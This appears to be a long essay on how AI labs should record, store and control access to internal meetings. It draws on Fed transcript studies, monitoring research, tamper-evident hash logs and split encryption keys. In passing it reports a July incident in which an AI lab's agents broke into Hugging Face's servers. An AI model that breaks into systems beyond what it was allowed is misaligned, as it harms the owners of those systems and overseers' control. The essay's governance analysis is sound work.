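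According to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In fact, staff had kept a typed transcript of each meeting. Most members learned this on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publication could turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

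The episode is useful to researchers because the change came from political pressure and surprised most members. The committee had not chosen it in order to change how it debated.

### Fewer open disagreements

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that publication made committee members less willing to disagree. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reports this pattern for opinions on interest rates and on the committee's "bias", its stated leaning on future policy.

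*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines what members said in discussion because official votes hide most disagreement. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, compared with 7% dissent in formal votes. An AI lab that records only who voted for a release would probably miss most of the doubts too.

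Iaryczower and colleagues also compared disagreement before and after the change over a longer period, using 347 meetings. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Before the change, governors disagreed about 29% of the time. Afterwards, allowing for economic conditions, their rate fell by about 10 percentage points, while the presidents' fell by about 4. The researchers also estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president.

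Part of the fall may have had nothing to do with transcripts, because members have less to argue about when the economy is calm. The difference between governors and presidents is more convincing evidence, since both groups faced the same economy.

### More preparation and less back-and-forth

Hansen and colleagues looked for discipline as well as conformity. They used software to count each member's words, questions and numbers and to sort the remarks by topic. Their main sample covers the four years on either side of the change and the 19 members serving at the time. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare remarks, from the discussion of policy, where they respond to the chair's proposal.

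After the change, the average member spoke 16% fewer times in the policy discussion but used 30% more words, so speeches were longer. The average member also used 45% more numbers and asked 29% fewer questions. However, staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed some short remarks.

The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings, which removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody equally. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

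| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | 48% more | 78% more |
| Times spoken | No detectable difference | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No detectable difference | 52% fewer |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | 3.5% higher |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers prepare better but conform more once the chair had stated a view.

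The evidence for conformity is stronger for questions than for dissent. The 3.5% figure comes from a statistical model that infers dissent from the topics a member discussed. When the researchers instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct classification of dissent, they detected no difference between newcomers and veterans.

Newcomers' greater use of numbers in the economic discussion is also weaker evidence of discipline than it looks, because the rise after 1993 might partly continue an earlier trend. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an invented date for the change, October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers again rose by about 48% relative to veterans', although the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The 78% rise in the policy discussion held up better, because the estimate for the invented date was negative.

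### Did the committee make better decisions?

Hansen and colleagues weighed better preparation against lost candour by measuring whether the topics a member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including on Greenspan, even though they took less part in the debate. The researchers infer that newcomers' extra preparation mattered at least as much as their conformity. But members can take up a topic without making a better decision, and the researchers don't claim that US monetary policy improved.

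Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the quality of the recommendations. They built a model in which each member has some information, leans towards higher or lower rates, and wants to look competent. In the model, publication increased the overall chance of a correct recommendation, mainly because members suppressed their leanings to appear unbiased. It improved recommendations in recessions but worsened them in booms. These results depend heavily on the model, since nobody can directly observe which recommendation was correct.

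The studies suggest that publication leads people to bring better evidence to a meeting but question each other less once they are there, which doesn't support the claim that publication simply ruins discussion.

### Why a sealed recording should have a weaker effect

Staff were already recording the committee before 1993, so these studies measure the effect of publication. Members could speak freely on tape because they thought only a few staff would hear the tapes. If an AI lab seals its recordings and opens them only after a serious incident, its meetings will be closer to the Fed's before 1993 than after, and it should expect smaller changes in what people say than these studies found, provided employees believe the recordings will stay sealed.

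Releasing a record after a long delay doesn't have the same effect as keeping it sealed. Committee members changed how they spoke even though the public would have to wait five years to read what they said.

Employees may also have good reason to doubt that recordings will stay sealed. Someone could steal them, a court could order their release, or an executive could change the rules on who may listen. Who is likely to read a transcript matters as much as how many people can. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, and the chair hears what governors say anyway. A lab researcher can lose a job within days, so they may hold back more if one senior manager can open the transcript tomorrow than if the public can read it in five years.

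The Bank of England has tried to keep both good preparation and open debate. Hansen and colleagues explain that its rate-setting committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on another. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the statements after eight years, but not of the debate. The drawback is that the public record shows each member's finished argument but not how colleagues changed that member's mind.

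### What monitoring does to performance, stress and trust

Research on workplace monitoring comes closer to testing recording itself, because many of the studies compare monitored workers with unmonitored ones. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, reach similar conclusions. They are *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), which covers 17,512 people, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022). The table gives correlations with monitoring, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

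| | Ravid and colleagues (73 samples) | Siegel and colleagues (70 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05, not distinguishable from zero | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02, not distinguishable from zero | −0.10 |

Monitoring seems to make work slightly more stressful without making people noticeably better at it. A correlation of 0.19 means that monitoring accounts for less than 4% of the variation in stress (0.19² ≈ 0.036). The two analyses probably also share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

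The effect of monitoring on trust is less clear. Siegel and colleagues left trust out because fewer studies had measured it, and Ravid's comparison of monitored and unmonitored workers doesn't include it either. The nearest evidence is indirect. Monitored workers were more likely to feel that their employer had invaded their privacy, with a correlation of 0.34, but this comes from only four samples and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources, among monitored workers. This may be because employees see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate.

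An employer's reason for monitoring may affect how well employees perform. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and performance when the purpose was safety or administration, and no detectable benefit when employers gave no purpose. But a good reason may not make monitoring less stressful. Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations for *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*. More heavily monitored workers reported more stress, and the researchers found no evidence that the perceived purpose or employees' say in decisions weakened this link.

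These findings are weak evidence about research meetings. One experiment that Siegel and colleagues mention had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and much of the field research took place in call centres. Lu (2026) also warns in *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of 41 sources, that results from routine tasks may not apply to creative or professional work. A lab can reasonably expect recording to add some stress, but it shouldn't promise managers that recording will make researchers more productive.

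### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Fear of punishment can also discourage people from speaking when nobody is recording them. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed at the start of October 2026 argued that this was happening to their colleagues still at the company.

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

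*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

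The researchers disputed this in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site or doing anything wrong in their contact with METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

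In the letter, they also said that talk about the dismissals was making current employees "afraid to speak". The three have an interest in presenting the dismissals this way, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could test the claim. The claim is still plausible because people who don't know which action got a colleague dismissed may avoid anything similar. An employee who heard only "mishandled sensitive information" might stop answering an outside evaluator's ordinary questions.

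Neither Forlini nor ABC News reports how OpenAI discovered the alleged violations, so the case isn't evidence that monitoring exposed the researchers. It does suggest that better records could have helped one side or the other. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing, which makes it harder for him to prove what it was. If Wang's request to IT survives as a dated ticket, it would support her explanation. A log that showed only that her user account opened the executive's mailbox could make her look guilty even if her explanation is true.

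### When a record protects the person who objected

A record can protect a dissenter by proving that they gave a warning. In April 2012, after the Fed had begun publishing transcripts, Governor Sarah Bloom Raskin voted with the committee to take no new action. But in the discussion she warned that markets might interpret the decision as a tightening of policy, a reservation that her vote alone would not have shown.

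Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned in a memo that failing seals in the boosters could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Six months later a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster published his memo, so nobody could claim the danger had been unknown.

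The memo helped Boisjoly's career less, and he later said colleagues shunned him after he testified. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against it on a conference call with NASA. The company's managers then left the call for a private discussion of about half an hour and came back recommending a launch. The written record didn't cover that discussion, so the commission had to reconstruct it from testimony.

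Whether a record encourages warnings depends partly on when people will read it. Suppose an employee thinks there is a chance *q* that a planned release will cause harm. If the employee objects, they gain *B* in reputation if a record later proves them right, lose *C* if it shows a false alarm, and lose *R* at once by annoying colleagues. Leaving aside any wish to prevent the harm, objecting is worthwhile if

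**qB − (1 − q)C − R > 0, or q > (C + R) / (B + C)**

With invented values of B = 10, C = 4 and R = 1, the employee objects only if the chance of harm is above 36%. If the lab keeps the record sealed unless harm occurs, nobody reads the false alarms, so C falls to zero. The employee then objects if the chance of harm is above 10%.

A sealed record could therefore encourage people to voice moderate doubts that they would keep out of a published one. This advantage disappears if managers can browse the record whenever they like, because they will see every false alarm. Retaliation can also remove the advantage. If the employee loses 8 instead of 1 by objecting, the threshold with a sealed record rises to 80%. Whistleblower law may reduce that loss, but it doesn't cover every employee or every objection.

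### How much of this applies to an AI lab

The Fed's experience probably applies best to formal release meetings. Participants there have time to prepare and can cite test results, and their reputations depend partly on the decision. If a lab tells them that the board will read the transcript, it should expect better-prepared arguments and fewer questions. The size of the changes at the Fed is a poor guide to their size at a lab, because a lab would rarely publish the transcript and its staff have less job security.

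The evidence from the Fed applies less well to early research discussions. The Fed's committee starts from staff forecasts and chooses among familiar options, whereas researchers trying to explain a model's odd behaviour may have only a hunch. If they asked fewer questions, that would do more damage than it does at the Fed, and better preparation would help less. The effect on newcomers is especially worrying, because the person who ran the test and noticed something strange may be one of the most junior people in the room.

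A lab's staff can also take a conversation off the record more easily than the Fed's committee can. The committee follows a policy close to a federal open-meetings law, which discourages the whole group from meeting informally beforehand. Greenspan still visited governors one by one before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Researchers who share an office can talk privately every day, so a lab may lose more of its discussion to unrecorded conversations than the Fed did.

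A lab could measure the effect on its own staff by randomly choosing which recurring meetings to record, announcing the choice at the start, and having someone in every meeting count the questions that junior staff ask. The observer should count by hand in both groups, since the unrecorded meetings will have no transcript.

Suppose junior staff ask an average of four questions per meeting, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one question, the lab would need about 63 recorded and 63 unrecorded meetings. At ten suitable meetings a week, that would take about three months, or longer if the same teams meet repeatedly, because their results would be related. The count wouldn't show which questions people had stopped asking, so the lab should also survey participants anonymously about what they held back.

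## Choosing a recording rule for each kind of conversation

Automatic recording preserves evidence that participants might leave out, but people may speak less freely when it is on, and a thief can steal whatever it stores. The balance of these effects depends on the kind of conversation, so a lab should choose a rule for each kind.

### Five recording rules

The table applies five possible rules to the Tuesday meeting about the dangerous test result.

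| Rule | What an investigator could learn later | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Event log only | Who met, when and for how long | The pattern of meetings |
| Required minutes of decisions and dissents | What the group decided, why, and who objected | The decision and an outline of the test result |
| Recording on by default, with a logged and explained pause | Most of what people said, and who paused the recording, when and why | Everything outside the pauses |
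| Short rolling buffer, saved only after an incident | Every word, if someone raises the alarm in time | The last few days of conversation, plus anything saved |
| Full content recording | Every word | Every word, as far back as the archive goes |

**Event log.** An event log can help identify a suspect without recording speech, as the office footage did in the OpenAI case. According to ABC News, officials described the hidden recorder as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. A list of badges and times would have revealed almost nothing about those conversations. But a log of the Tuesday meeting couldn't show who argued for delay.

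**Minutes.** Lawyers often prefer minutes written by a person to an AI transcript, because a transcript preserves jokes and mistaken remarks that could end up in court. Doug Raymond, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, says minutes should have "the emphasis that the board would like". That may help a board in a lawsuit, but it also gives an investigator reason to distrust the minutes.

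A lab can reduce this problem by specifying what minutes must contain. The US open-meetings law, reproduced in EPIC's *Text of the Government in the Sunshine Act*, has a usable list. Where the law allows minutes, they must cover every matter discussed, each action and the reasons for it, each view expressed, any roll-call votes, and the documents the group considered. A lab could also let each participant correct the draft minutes and attach a dissent.

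The same law requires agencies to keep a full transcript or recording of most closed meetings, including those closed to protect trade secrets or classified information. It allows minutes instead only for certain financial matters and legal proceedings. Congress evidently didn't think secrecy alone was a reason to avoid recording, but it passed the law in 1976, before AI models could search thousands of hours of tape.

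**Recording with a logged pause.** US federal agents follow a similar rule when they question people they have arrested. The DOJ Audit Division's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of its Policy* (2024) explains that agents must normally record from the moment the person enters the interview room. They can skip recording if the person will talk only without it, if public safety or national security requires it, or if recording isn't practicable. To skip it for any other reason, they need the agreement of a senior agent and the chief federal prosecutor for the area, or their deputies. Agents must document every exception.

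The auditors found problems in 17 of 81 case files and described them as mostly administrative. Six files had neither evidence of a recording nor a stated exception. The auditors didn't choose the files at random, so that share may not be typical. At a lab, a gap like this could come from a technical fault, a forgotten log entry or concealment. Software could check each week that every meeting that was supposed to be recorded has either a recording or an explanation.

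A **rolling buffer** keeps the most recent stretch of sound and continually overwrites the oldest. Aircraft cockpits have used them for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum recording length for newly built aircraft from two hours to 25, because investigators kept finding that recorders had overwritten the evidence.

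In July 2017, for example, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. They descended to 100 feet and flew over waiting aircraft before climbing away. Investigators were notified 46 hours later, and by then the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. Even a 25-hour recorder could have lost it if the aircraft had stayed in service.

A buffer works best for events that people notice at once, such as a server break-in. It works poorly for release decisions, because the harm may appear months later. Any participant should be able to save the buffer, since the person running the meeting may have a reason to let it expire.

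### A break-even test

To choose between minutes and a recording, a lab can compare what the recording would add with what it would cost. Let *n* be the chance that someone will need the recording, and *V* how much more useful it would be than minutes. Let *s* be the chance that it leaks, *H* the harm a leak would do, and *K* the cost of people speaking less freely. The lab should record the content when

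**n × V > s × H + K**

*H* covers only the harm beyond what leaked minutes would cause. *K* applies to every recorded meeting, whether or not anyone plays the recording, so the formula doesn't multiply it by a probability. *V*, *H* and *K* can be in any unit, but it must be the same for all three.

Suppose a research team holds a brainstorm. There is a 2% chance that someone will need a recording, which would be worth 500 units more than written minutes. There is a 0.5% chance of a leak, which would do 1,000 units of harm, and the loss of candour from recording is 8 units.

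- Expected benefit: 2% × 500 = 10
- Expected cost: 0.5% × 1,000 + 8 = 13

The cost exceeds the benefit, so the team should keep minutes. If a call is about a security incident, and the chance that someone will need the recording is 30% with everything else the same, the benefit rises to 30% × 500 = 150. This is far above the cost of 13, so the lab should record the call.

### When the inputs are uncertain

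Nobody can know these inputs precisely, but a lab can work out which values would change the answer. At a cost of 13, recording is worthwhile if the chance of needing the recording is above 13 / 500, or 2.6%. Managers may find it easier to judge whether they would need more than one brainstorm recording in 38 than to estimate the chance directly.

The FAA did something similar because it couldn't estimate how many accidents longer recordings would prevent. It put the cost at up to $69.7 million over 20 years and valued each life saved at $13.7 million, so preventing about five deaths would cover the cost. The cost estimate included the extra price of the recorders but not the harm from pilots speaking less freely. An AI lab should include that kind of harm in its own estimate.

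A lab can also try a range for each input. In the next table, the chance of a leak runs from 0.2% to 2% and the loss of candour from 4 to 15. The chance of needing the recording runs from 1% to 5% for the brainstorm and from 10% to 50% for the incident call.

| | Original estimates | Inputs that most favour recording | Inputs that least favour recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brainstorm** | 10 against 13: minutes | 25 against 6: record | 5 against 35: minutes |
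| **Incident call** | 150 against 13: record | 250 against 6: record | 50 against 35: record |

The lab can decide to record incident calls with some confidence, because even the least favourable inputs support recording them. Whether to record brainstorms depends on which inputs are right.

Averages can also hide differences within a category. Suppose one brainstorm in ten turns to a dangerous test result. For that brainstorm, the chance of needing a recording is 11% and the recording's added value is 2,300. For each of the other nine, the figures are 1% and 300. The averages are still 2% and 500, but a recording is worth 253 for the dangerous discussion and only 3 for an ordinary one. The lab should therefore keep minutes of most brainstorms and start recording, with everyone's consent, when the conversation turns to a dangerous result.

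A buffer may help in close cases. If the 0.5% chance of a leak applies to a recording kept for a year, keeping it for only a week cuts the chance to about 0.01% and the expected harm from 5 to 0.1. But if half of the times someone needs the recording come after that week, the benefit of recording the brainstorm also falls, from 10 to 5. The buffer is then worthwhile only if the harm from lost candour is less than 4.9. That harm depends on whether employees believe the lab deletes the recordings.

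The formula treats each recording separately, although one theft could expose the whole archive. If 1,000 brainstorm recordings are stored in one place, a 0.5% chance of a leak may mean a 0.5% chance that they all leak. The average loss per recording is still 5, but a lab that couldn't survive a leak of the whole archive should give that risk extra weight.

### Who should set the inputs

People whom the lab may later investigate should not set these numbers alone. The loss of candour is especially easy to exaggerate because nobody can observe it directly. Executives who don't want incident calls recorded could raise the estimate of that loss from 8 to 150. The drawbacks of recording would then total 155, just above the benefit of 150, and the test would favour minutes.

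Honest people can be biased too. Security staff may overstate the chance of a leak because they would take the blame for one, while investigators may overstate how useful recordings are.

The lab can divide the estimates among different people. The security team can estimate the chance of a leak, and an anonymous staff survey can help estimate how much less candidly people would speak if recorded. Someone who doesn't attend the meetings, such as an adviser to the board, can estimate how often the lab will need the recordings and how much they will add. The board should approve the rule and put the estimates on file before anyone knows which meetings will become controversial.

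### Six conversations

The procedure for any kind of conversation has five steps:

1. Check whether the law, or someone's right to refuse, already settles the matter.
2. Keep an event log, and require minutes if the group may decide something important.
3. Run the break-even test with a range of inputs, and record if the benefit is clearly higher.
4. If the answer depends on the inputs, divide the category or try a buffer.
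5. If recording wins but some parts would be unusually harmful to leak, allow a logged pause.

The inputs in the table are again invented, so a lab should replace them with its own.

| Conversation | Benefit of recording | Cost of recording | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research brainstorm | 2% × 500 = 10 | 0.5% × 1,000 + 8 = 13 | Minutes; start recording if a dangerous result comes up |
| Release decision | 10% × 500 = 50 | 0.5% × 1,000 + 20 = 25 | Recording with a logged pause, plus signed minutes |
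| Security incident | 30% × 500 = 150 | 0.5% × 1,000 + 8 = 13 | Full recording |
| Safety complaint | 40% × 200 = 80 | 0.5% × 4,000 + 100 = 120 | Minutes that the employee can correct and sign; recording only if the employee wants it |
| Legal advice | 5% × 100 = 5 | 0.5% × 4,000 + 40 = 60 | Event log and the lawyer's own notes |
| Government briefing | 10% × 500 = 50 | 2% × 5,000 + 20 = 120 | Minutes that both sides approve |

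**Release decision.** A recording of the meeting may miss what people said beforehand. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*).

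If these accounts are right, a recorder in the release meeting might have missed the important statements. Signed minutes can help by listing each claim the decision relies on and who made it. If the minutes include "No safety review needed, according to the legal team", the head of that team has to confirm or correct the claim before signing.

**Security incident.** Opening an incident in the lab's tracking system should turn on recording for the call, so that nobody has to remember it during an emergency. As each person joins, the software should announce that it is recording. If an intruder may still be inside the lab's network, participants should use a separate recorder. They should also take legal questions to a separate call.

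**Safety complaint.** An employee who reports a danger risks more than the manager who hears the report, so the employee should choose the kind of record. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires an organisation to get the employee's consent before recording a spoken report, and to let the employee check, correct and sign the transcript or minutes. A lab outside Europe could adopt the same rule. Signed minutes give the employee proof of the warning and make it harder for the lab to claim later that it was vague.

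**Legal advice.** Recording could make the advice worse. 2Civility's *When AI Notetakers Enter Your Client Meetings*, from an Illinois commission on lawyers' professional conduct, warns that lawyers may be less willing to think aloud or admit weaknesses in a case, and that clients may hold back facts. It also says lawyers can ask clients not to record. If a lab uses an AI note-taker, the lawyer should check the summary for errors before anyone relies on it.

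US courts are still working out how far legal confidentiality covers material made with AI. The ABA Journal mentions a federal court in New York that refused to protect AI-created documents an executive had sent to his lawyer. Judges in Detroit and Colorado did protect AI material produced by people representing themselves. None of these rulings involved a transcript of a meeting with a lawyer, so a lab that records one takes a risk that is still hard to measure.

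**Government briefing.** The invented chance of a leak is four times higher here because foreign intelligence services have an interest in such meetings. The officials may also have their own rules on recording, and a lab that ignored them might not get another briefing. The two sides should agree on one set of minutes within a few days, because separate accounts may conflict. If the meeting covers classified information, the government's rules apply to the minutes too.

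### The case for recording everything automatically

If the recording rule depends on the kind of conversation, managers who want to avoid a record can call a release decision a brainstorm. If the lab recorded every meeting, the label wouldn't matter, and turning on a recorder wouldn't look like an accusation. A uniform rule is also easier to check, because any missing recording would need an explanation. And people often can't tell beforehand which conversations will matter.

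We can measure the risk of mislabelling in the same units. Recording a genuine brainstorm does 13 units of harm and brings 10 of benefit, a net loss of 3. Recording a release decision gains 25. If the lab can't tell them apart, recording every "brainstorm" is worthwhile only when more than about 11% of them are really release decisions. But people who deliberately mislabel a meeting probably have something to hide. If that raises the chance of needing those recordings from 10% to 50%, each one gains 225, and the threshold falls to about 1.3%, or one meeting in 76. A lab that suspects widespread mislabelling therefore has good reason to record everything.

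An easier solution is to make mislabelling useless. The lab's release software could block a model's release until someone enters the reference number of a recorded meeting where it was approved. Managers could still settle the matter privately and then act out the recorded meeting, but recording every brainstorm wouldn't prevent that either.

A lab also can't make the rule completely uniform, because some people have a legal right to refuse recording. Even where everyone consents, recording every complaint and legal consultation would discourage some of the conversations a lab most needs its staff to have.

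### The case for leaving the choice to participants

The people in a conversation usually know best how sensitive it is. They can also tell when a colleague has stopped talking because of the recorder. If they choose what to record, the archive stays small, and the lab doesn't have to treat every employee as a suspect.

Pilots made similar points about longer cockpit recordings. The FAA received 114 comments, and 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared that employers would misinterpret conversations and that crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents. Others worried that a 25-hour recording would expose pilots to scrutiny over earlier, unrelated flights.

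The FAA went ahead, partly because its own rules bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences. But it doesn't control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, so the pilots' fear of their employers remains. That fear applies even more at an AI lab, where the employer owns the recording from the start. A lab that wants candid meetings should promise in writing not to use the recordings for performance reviews or minor discipline.

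These concerns support strict limits on how a lab uses recordings, but they don't justify letting participants alone decide whether to record. Participants bear most of the embarrassment if a recording comes out, while much of the benefit of recording goes to people outside the room, such as the board, customers or anyone the model might harm. Even honest participants will therefore tend to record less than those people would want. The Google chat cases show how an organisation can lose evidence when employees decide what to keep.

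A lab can still give participants some choice by treating its rule as a minimum. If the rule for brainstorms is to take minutes, a team can also record a brainstorm on the lab's own system if every member agrees. If the rule for release decisions is to record them, the team can pause the recording and log the reason, but can't switch to minutes. The exceptions are legal advice and government briefings, where participants shouldn't add a recording without approval from the lawyer or the officials.

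## Storing the record and deciding who may open it

A lab that records a meeting has to stop people from altering the recording or opening it without good reason. It can do both and still use the recording for accountability, because it can prove that a recording is unchanged without letting anyone hear it, and an investigator can read one passage without opening the rest of the archive.

### A chain of hashes

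A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect later changes or deletions but doesn't prevent them. Crosby and Wallach presented the best-known design in 2009 in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They argued that nobody can practically stop the person who runs a log from destroying or altering it, and aimed instead to make sure that somebody would notice.

The basic tool is a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns anything from one word to a ten-hour recording into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. As far as is publicly known, nobody can find two files with the same SHA-256 code.

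In a chain, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

**hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)**

Suppose the log of the Tuesday meeting has four entries, and somebody later edits the second to hide who paused the recording. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:00, recording starts | 7c1e | 7c1e |
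| 2. 10:20, head of research pauses it (edited to "chair pauses it") | 03b9 | e64a |
| 3. 10:35, recording resumes | d582 | 19f7 |
| 4. 11:00, meeting ends | 4a6d | b03c |

If the culprit changes only the text of entry 2, the text no longer matches its hash. If they correct that hash too, entry 3 no longer matches its own hash, which depends on entry 2's. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

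The chain is then consistent again, so nothing in the log looks wrong. But the last hash is now b03c instead of 4a6d. If the lab sent 4a6d to someone outside the lab on Tuesday evening, that person can prove that the log has changed.

The last hash reveals nothing about what people said, so the lab can safely give it to an auditor or publish it. The lab should share a new hash often, because an insider can rewrite anything logged since the previous one was shared without leaving a trace. If the lab shares a hash only at midnight, someone who regrets what was said in a morning meeting has until then to edit the log.

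### A tree with short proofs

A chain is slow to check when the log is large. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead. With four entries, it works like this:

1. The software calculates a hash for each entry: A, B, C and D.
2. It combines A and B into a new hash, AB, and C and D into CD.
3. It combines AB and CD into a single top hash, which the lab sends outside.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the lab gives an auditor that entry and the hashes A and CD. The auditor calculates B from the entry, then AB, then the top hash, and compares the result with the one the lab sent out earlier. If somebody has edited entry 2, all three hashes will be different. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries.

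The proof needs only one more hash each time the log doubles, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27 hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, that proof was 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a chain. The prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. A lab with 1,000 employees who each generated 1,000 entries a day would add about 12 a second.

An auditor can sometimes work out what a short entry says from its hash. If entry 1 can say only "approved" or "rejected", the auditor can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

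The lab can also use the tree to prove that today's log still contains everything in last week's. This catches a lab that keeps one version for its board and another for a regulator, but only if the board and the regulator compare the hashes they received. Crosby and Wallach stress that the method depends on regular checks and at least one honest auditor.

Web browsers rely on a public system of this kind. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of those certificates so that a site's owner can discover one issued to an impostor. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone with a signed timestamp from a log can demand proof that the log contains the matching entry. If the log's operator can't supply that proof, that is evidence that the log isn't working properly.

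A lab could copy the idea by sending every participant a signed receipt after a recorded meeting. If somebody later removed the meeting from the log, any of the five researchers could use their receipt to show that it had been logged.

The lab doesn't have to keep everything in a log like this forever. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete old entries and prove that nobody deleted any others. If the lab keeps the hash of a deleted transcript, it can also check whether a leaked copy is genuine.

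### What a tamper-evident log can't show

The log can't show an event that nobody logged. If the head of research stops the recorder before the meeting and holds the discussion anyway, the log remains intact. Regularly comparing the log with the calendar and the door reader's records may reveal the gap.

The log also cannot show that an entry is true. If a manager makes a false claim in a release meeting, the log will preserve it exactly. This may even make the claim more convincing, because people can easily mistake proof that a statement is unchanged for proof that it is correct. The lab should let people dispute an entry by adding a later one, and leave the original in place.

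### Splitting the key

The lab also has to encrypt recordings, because a tamper-evident log doesn't keep anyone from reading them. Whoever has the key can open them. A *split key* is a decryption key divided so that several people must act together to use it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the lab wants any three of five people to be able to recover it. Software picks a random curve of the form y = 7 + ax + bx², here with a = 2 and b = 1, and gives each person the height of the curve at one point:

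| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

The shares of holders 1, 2 and 3 rise by 5 and then by 7. On a curve of this kind, the rise changes by the same amount each time, so the rise before 10 must have been 3, and the key is 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 1 and 2 can't work this out alone, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their two shares. Real keys are much larger numbers, and the software uses a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

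The lab has to choose how many holders must agree. As an illustration, suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, by theft, bribery or pressure, and is available 90% of the time when somebody makes a proper request. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is

**10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%**

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance of improper opening | Chance that a proper request succeeds |
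|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

If one person held the only key, the figures would be 5% and 90%, so requiring three of five is better in both respects.

It is optimistic to assume that the holders' risks are independent. Suppose a single event, such as a flaw in an app that every holder uses, has a 1% chance of exposing all five shares. Even if each holder's total risk is still 5%, the chance of improper opening rises ninefold, to about 1.1%. The split protects the recordings even less if three of the holders report to the chief executive and will do as they are told, because the chief executive can then open any recording alone.

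The holders should therefore have different employers and keep their shares on different kinds of device. A lab might choose its head of security, a researcher elected by the staff, an independent director, an outside lawyer and an auditor. They should also keep offline copies, so that a network failure doesn't lock all of them out during an emergency.

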